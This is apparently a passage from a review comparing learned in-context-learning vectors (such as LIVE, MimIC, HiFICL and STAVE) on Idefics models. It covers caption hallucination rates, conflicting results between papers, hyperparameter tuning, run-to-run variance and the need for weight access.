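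| | Idefics-9b, absent | Idefics-9b, present | Idefics2 (Li), absent | Idefics2 (Li), present | Idefics2 (Ding), absent | Idefics2 (Ding), present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 5.9 | 30.7 | 2.8 | 27.2 | 3.4 | 35.7 |
| Demonstrations | 16.8 | 42.6 | 5.6 | 44.2 | 3.1 | 41.8 |
| Function vector | 28.3 | 27.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Task vector | 8.9 | 36.2 | – | – | – | – |
| LoRA | 17.4 | 42.9 | 3.3 | 44.3 | 2.5 | 43.6 |
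| LIVE | 8.7 | 42.8 | 4.4 | 44.8 | 2.6 | 43.2 |
| MimIC | 8.5 | 43.3 | 4.0 | 45.4 | 3.5 | 45.6 |
| Hyper-ICL | 8.3 | 44.0 | – | – | – | – |
| HiFICL | – | – | 3.2 | 45.7 | 3.3 | 46.0 |
| STAVE | – | – | – | – | 2.2 | 44.2 |

Jiang and colleagues label the two CHAIR measures inconsistently. CHAIRs is the share of captions that mention an absent object, and CHAIRi is the share of object mentions that refer to one. For 32 demonstrations, one of their tables lists CHAIRs as 16.78% and CHAIRi as 9.77%, while another swaps the two values. The first version, which Alipour Talemi and colleagues also use, is more plausible because captions usually name more than one object, so the share of captions with an error should be higher than the share of mentions.

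The function vector did worst by far. Its captions named an absent object 28% of the time and named fewer of the objects that were present than zero-shot captions did. Yet its CIDEr score was 74.01, compared with 63.06 for zero-shot. Since the captions were less accurate, the vector must have raised the score by improving their wording or length.

Idefics-9b named absent objects more often with LIVE, MimIC or Hyper-ICL than it did zero-shot, but only about half as often as it did with 32 demonstrations. Its rate of naming absent objects was 7.2% with 4 demonstrations, 7.0% with 8 and 7.7% with 16, but 16.8% with 32. Going from 16 to 32 demonstrations increased the share of present objects it named by only half a point. With MimIC, the rate for absent objects was 8.5% when the teacher had 32 demonstrations and 5.5% when it had 16, and the model named almost as many of the present objects with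 the 16-shot teacher.

The two sets of results for Idefics2 conflict. Li and colleagues found that every trained method named absent objects more often than the zero-shot model. Ding and colleagues found that LoRA, LIVE, HiFICL and STAVE did so less often than the zero-shot model, and MimIC about as often. The two groups also disagree about whether demonstrations increase these errors and whether LIVE or MimIC makes more of them.

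Some of this conflict comes from the zero-shot captions. In the results from Li and colleagues, zero-shot CHAIRs is 2.8% and CHAIRi is 3.3%. If each faulty caption names one absent object, the average caption mentions only about 0.85 objects, so many must mention none. Captions that mention so few objects have few chances to include a wrong one. HiFICL's captions mention about 1.5 objects by the same calculation, and only 2.2% of those mentions are wrong. HiFICL therefore has a higher error rate than zero-shot per caption but a lower one per object mentioned.

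STAVE has the lowest rate in the table, but its lead over LoRA and LIVE is too small to be reliable. In a separate ablation, Ding and colleagues measured a rate of 2.6% for STAVE with the same form of training, which would put it level with LIVE. STAVE's advantage over MimIC and HiFICL is clearer.

### Limits of the evaluations

Choosing the best epoch by its score on the evaluation questions inflates most of the main scores for MimIC, Hyper-ICL, HiFICL and STAVE, but it probably did not create STAVE's lead. Ding and colleagues found that, on four combinations of model and dataset, STAVE beat its strongest rival's best score in both the fourth and fifth of its five epochs.

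The settings of rival methods are a larger concern. Li and colleagues chose HiFICL's rank separately for each task. Using rank 8 for every task lowered three of its six scores, by 0.6 points on OK-VQA with Idefics2 and by about one point on both OK-VQA with LLaVA-Interleave and captioning with Idefics2. Ding and colleagues used rank 8 when they reran HiFICL, and some of STAVE's leads over HiFICL are no larger than these drops. Researchers have good reason to tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's, so differences of about a point are weak evidence of which method is better.

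Jiang et al. and Li et al. also give a single score for most comparisons, without a measure of variation between runs. In the repeated runs by Ding et al., the standard deviation was often below one point, but it reached 4.1 points for one version of prompt tuning and 9.1 for LIVE, so a single run of either could be badly misleading.

The multimodal models in these four papers all have roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models might follow written instructions about answer format more reliably, leaving less for vectors to correct, or they might have more unused knowledge for vectors to bring out. The tasks are also narrow. STAVE's image tests use one query image and ask for a short answer or caption, and Ding and colleagues leave multi-image prompts, video and long-form reasoning to future work.

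A more practical limit is access to the model. Training a vector requires the model's weights, and using it requires changing activations or input embeddings. Companies that offer closed models generally let users send text and images but not edit embeddings or activations, so their users could benefit from these vectors only if the company trained and applied them. Anyone who can send several images in a prompt can use demonstrations.
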